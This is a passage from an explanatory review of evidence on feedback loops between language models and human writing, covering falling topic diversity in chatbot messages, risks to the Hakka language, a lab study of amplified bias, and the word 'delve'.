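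On these concepts, the diversity of messages to GPT-4 fell over the year, while that of messages to GPT-3.5 rose. Both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot.

They also looked for sudden changes in trend when the website switched to a new model version. By their main measure, the diversity of value-related concepts turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Other measures mostly agreed, but one turned upwards at the last switch (p = 0.06). In a separate analysis that followed the most active 1% of users, diversity fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the falls were significant. The fall on the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

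Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden change in a trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it, though not necessarily through a feedback loop. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse others or give longer answers, and any of these could change what people ask. Users may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt that this explains the differences on value-related topics. Data on GPT-4 are missing for four months.

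Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and they call the evidence early-stage. Their explanation also requires each new version to have learned from what earlier versions' users wrote, which they assume without having seen the training data. A message to a chatbot shows what someone wants from it, which may be quite different from what they believe, so someone who asks about fewer political topics hasn't necessarily changed their mind about any of them.

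### Languages with few writers

The loop might affect small languages most, because they have the fewest human-written texts to counteract it. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) examines this possibility for Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. Chang presents no new data but offers eight propositions for others to test.

People who would like to use Hakka may switch to a dominant language if chatbots handle Hakka badly. They would then write less Hakka, and later models would have less Hakka text to train on. But a model that writes Hakka well could also cause harm if it mostly uses one standard variety. Teachers and officials might reuse its text, and local vocabulary or forms of politeness could become rarer in later corpora.

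Chang treats the studies by Agarwal and colleagues and by Sourati and colleagues as evidence that such mechanisms are plausible, but stresses that neither shows a decline in Hakka. A decline would be hard to show because changes in people's social surroundings already affected Hakka's survival. Corrections by speakers, public support or new sources of data could also interrupt the process.

AI might increase the amount of Hakka that people write, without much loss of variety. Chang argues that the number of machine-written pages is a poor measure of success, and that it matters more who takes part, which tasks people can do in the language and which varieties remain available.

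The earlier formula for mixed corpora shows why the distinction matters. Suppose people write 1,000 pages of Hakka each year, and models start adding 9,000. Yearly output grows tenfold, but the human share falls to 10%, which is low enough for lock-in in the two-view example. Each new page might be good Hakka even as the collection loses its dialects. Vanmassenhove points out that evaluations often compare one machine-written text with one human text, a method that would miss this loss.

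### Whether anyone has seen the whole loop

Randomised experiments show that people adopt a model's words and opinions, at least briefly, and the retraining experiments show that models learn from the text of earlier models. The podcast study provides good evidence that ChatGPT changed how people speak. The evidence linking models to the growing uniformity of public writing and the falls in diversity on WildChat is correlational. No study appears to have followed a particular norm from a model to its users and then, through their writing, into a later model.

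In a laboratory study, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained a program on people's judgements of whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. The program exaggerated a slight bias in those judgements. When other people saw its answers, they changed their own in 33% of the cases where it disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of the cases where it agreed. The experiment traced influence from people to a program and back to people, but the program was not a language model. Completing a cycle from model to model would also have required training a second program on the changed judgements.

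Outside the laboratory, "delve" has perhaps come closest to completing a loop of influence from models to people and back. ChatGPT used the word unusually often, people began to say it and then to avoid it, and later GPT models used it less than human writers do. Yakura and colleagues think OpenAI was reacting to the word's reputation. If so, the models changed because a developer intervened, which the copying formulas would have to represent as a new content bias. The intervention also made the word less common in the models' output, whereas lock-in would have entrenched it. OpenAI could respond to "delve" because users had noticed it, but in the experiments with biased assistants and with "mug" and "cup", most participants did not notice what they were picking up.
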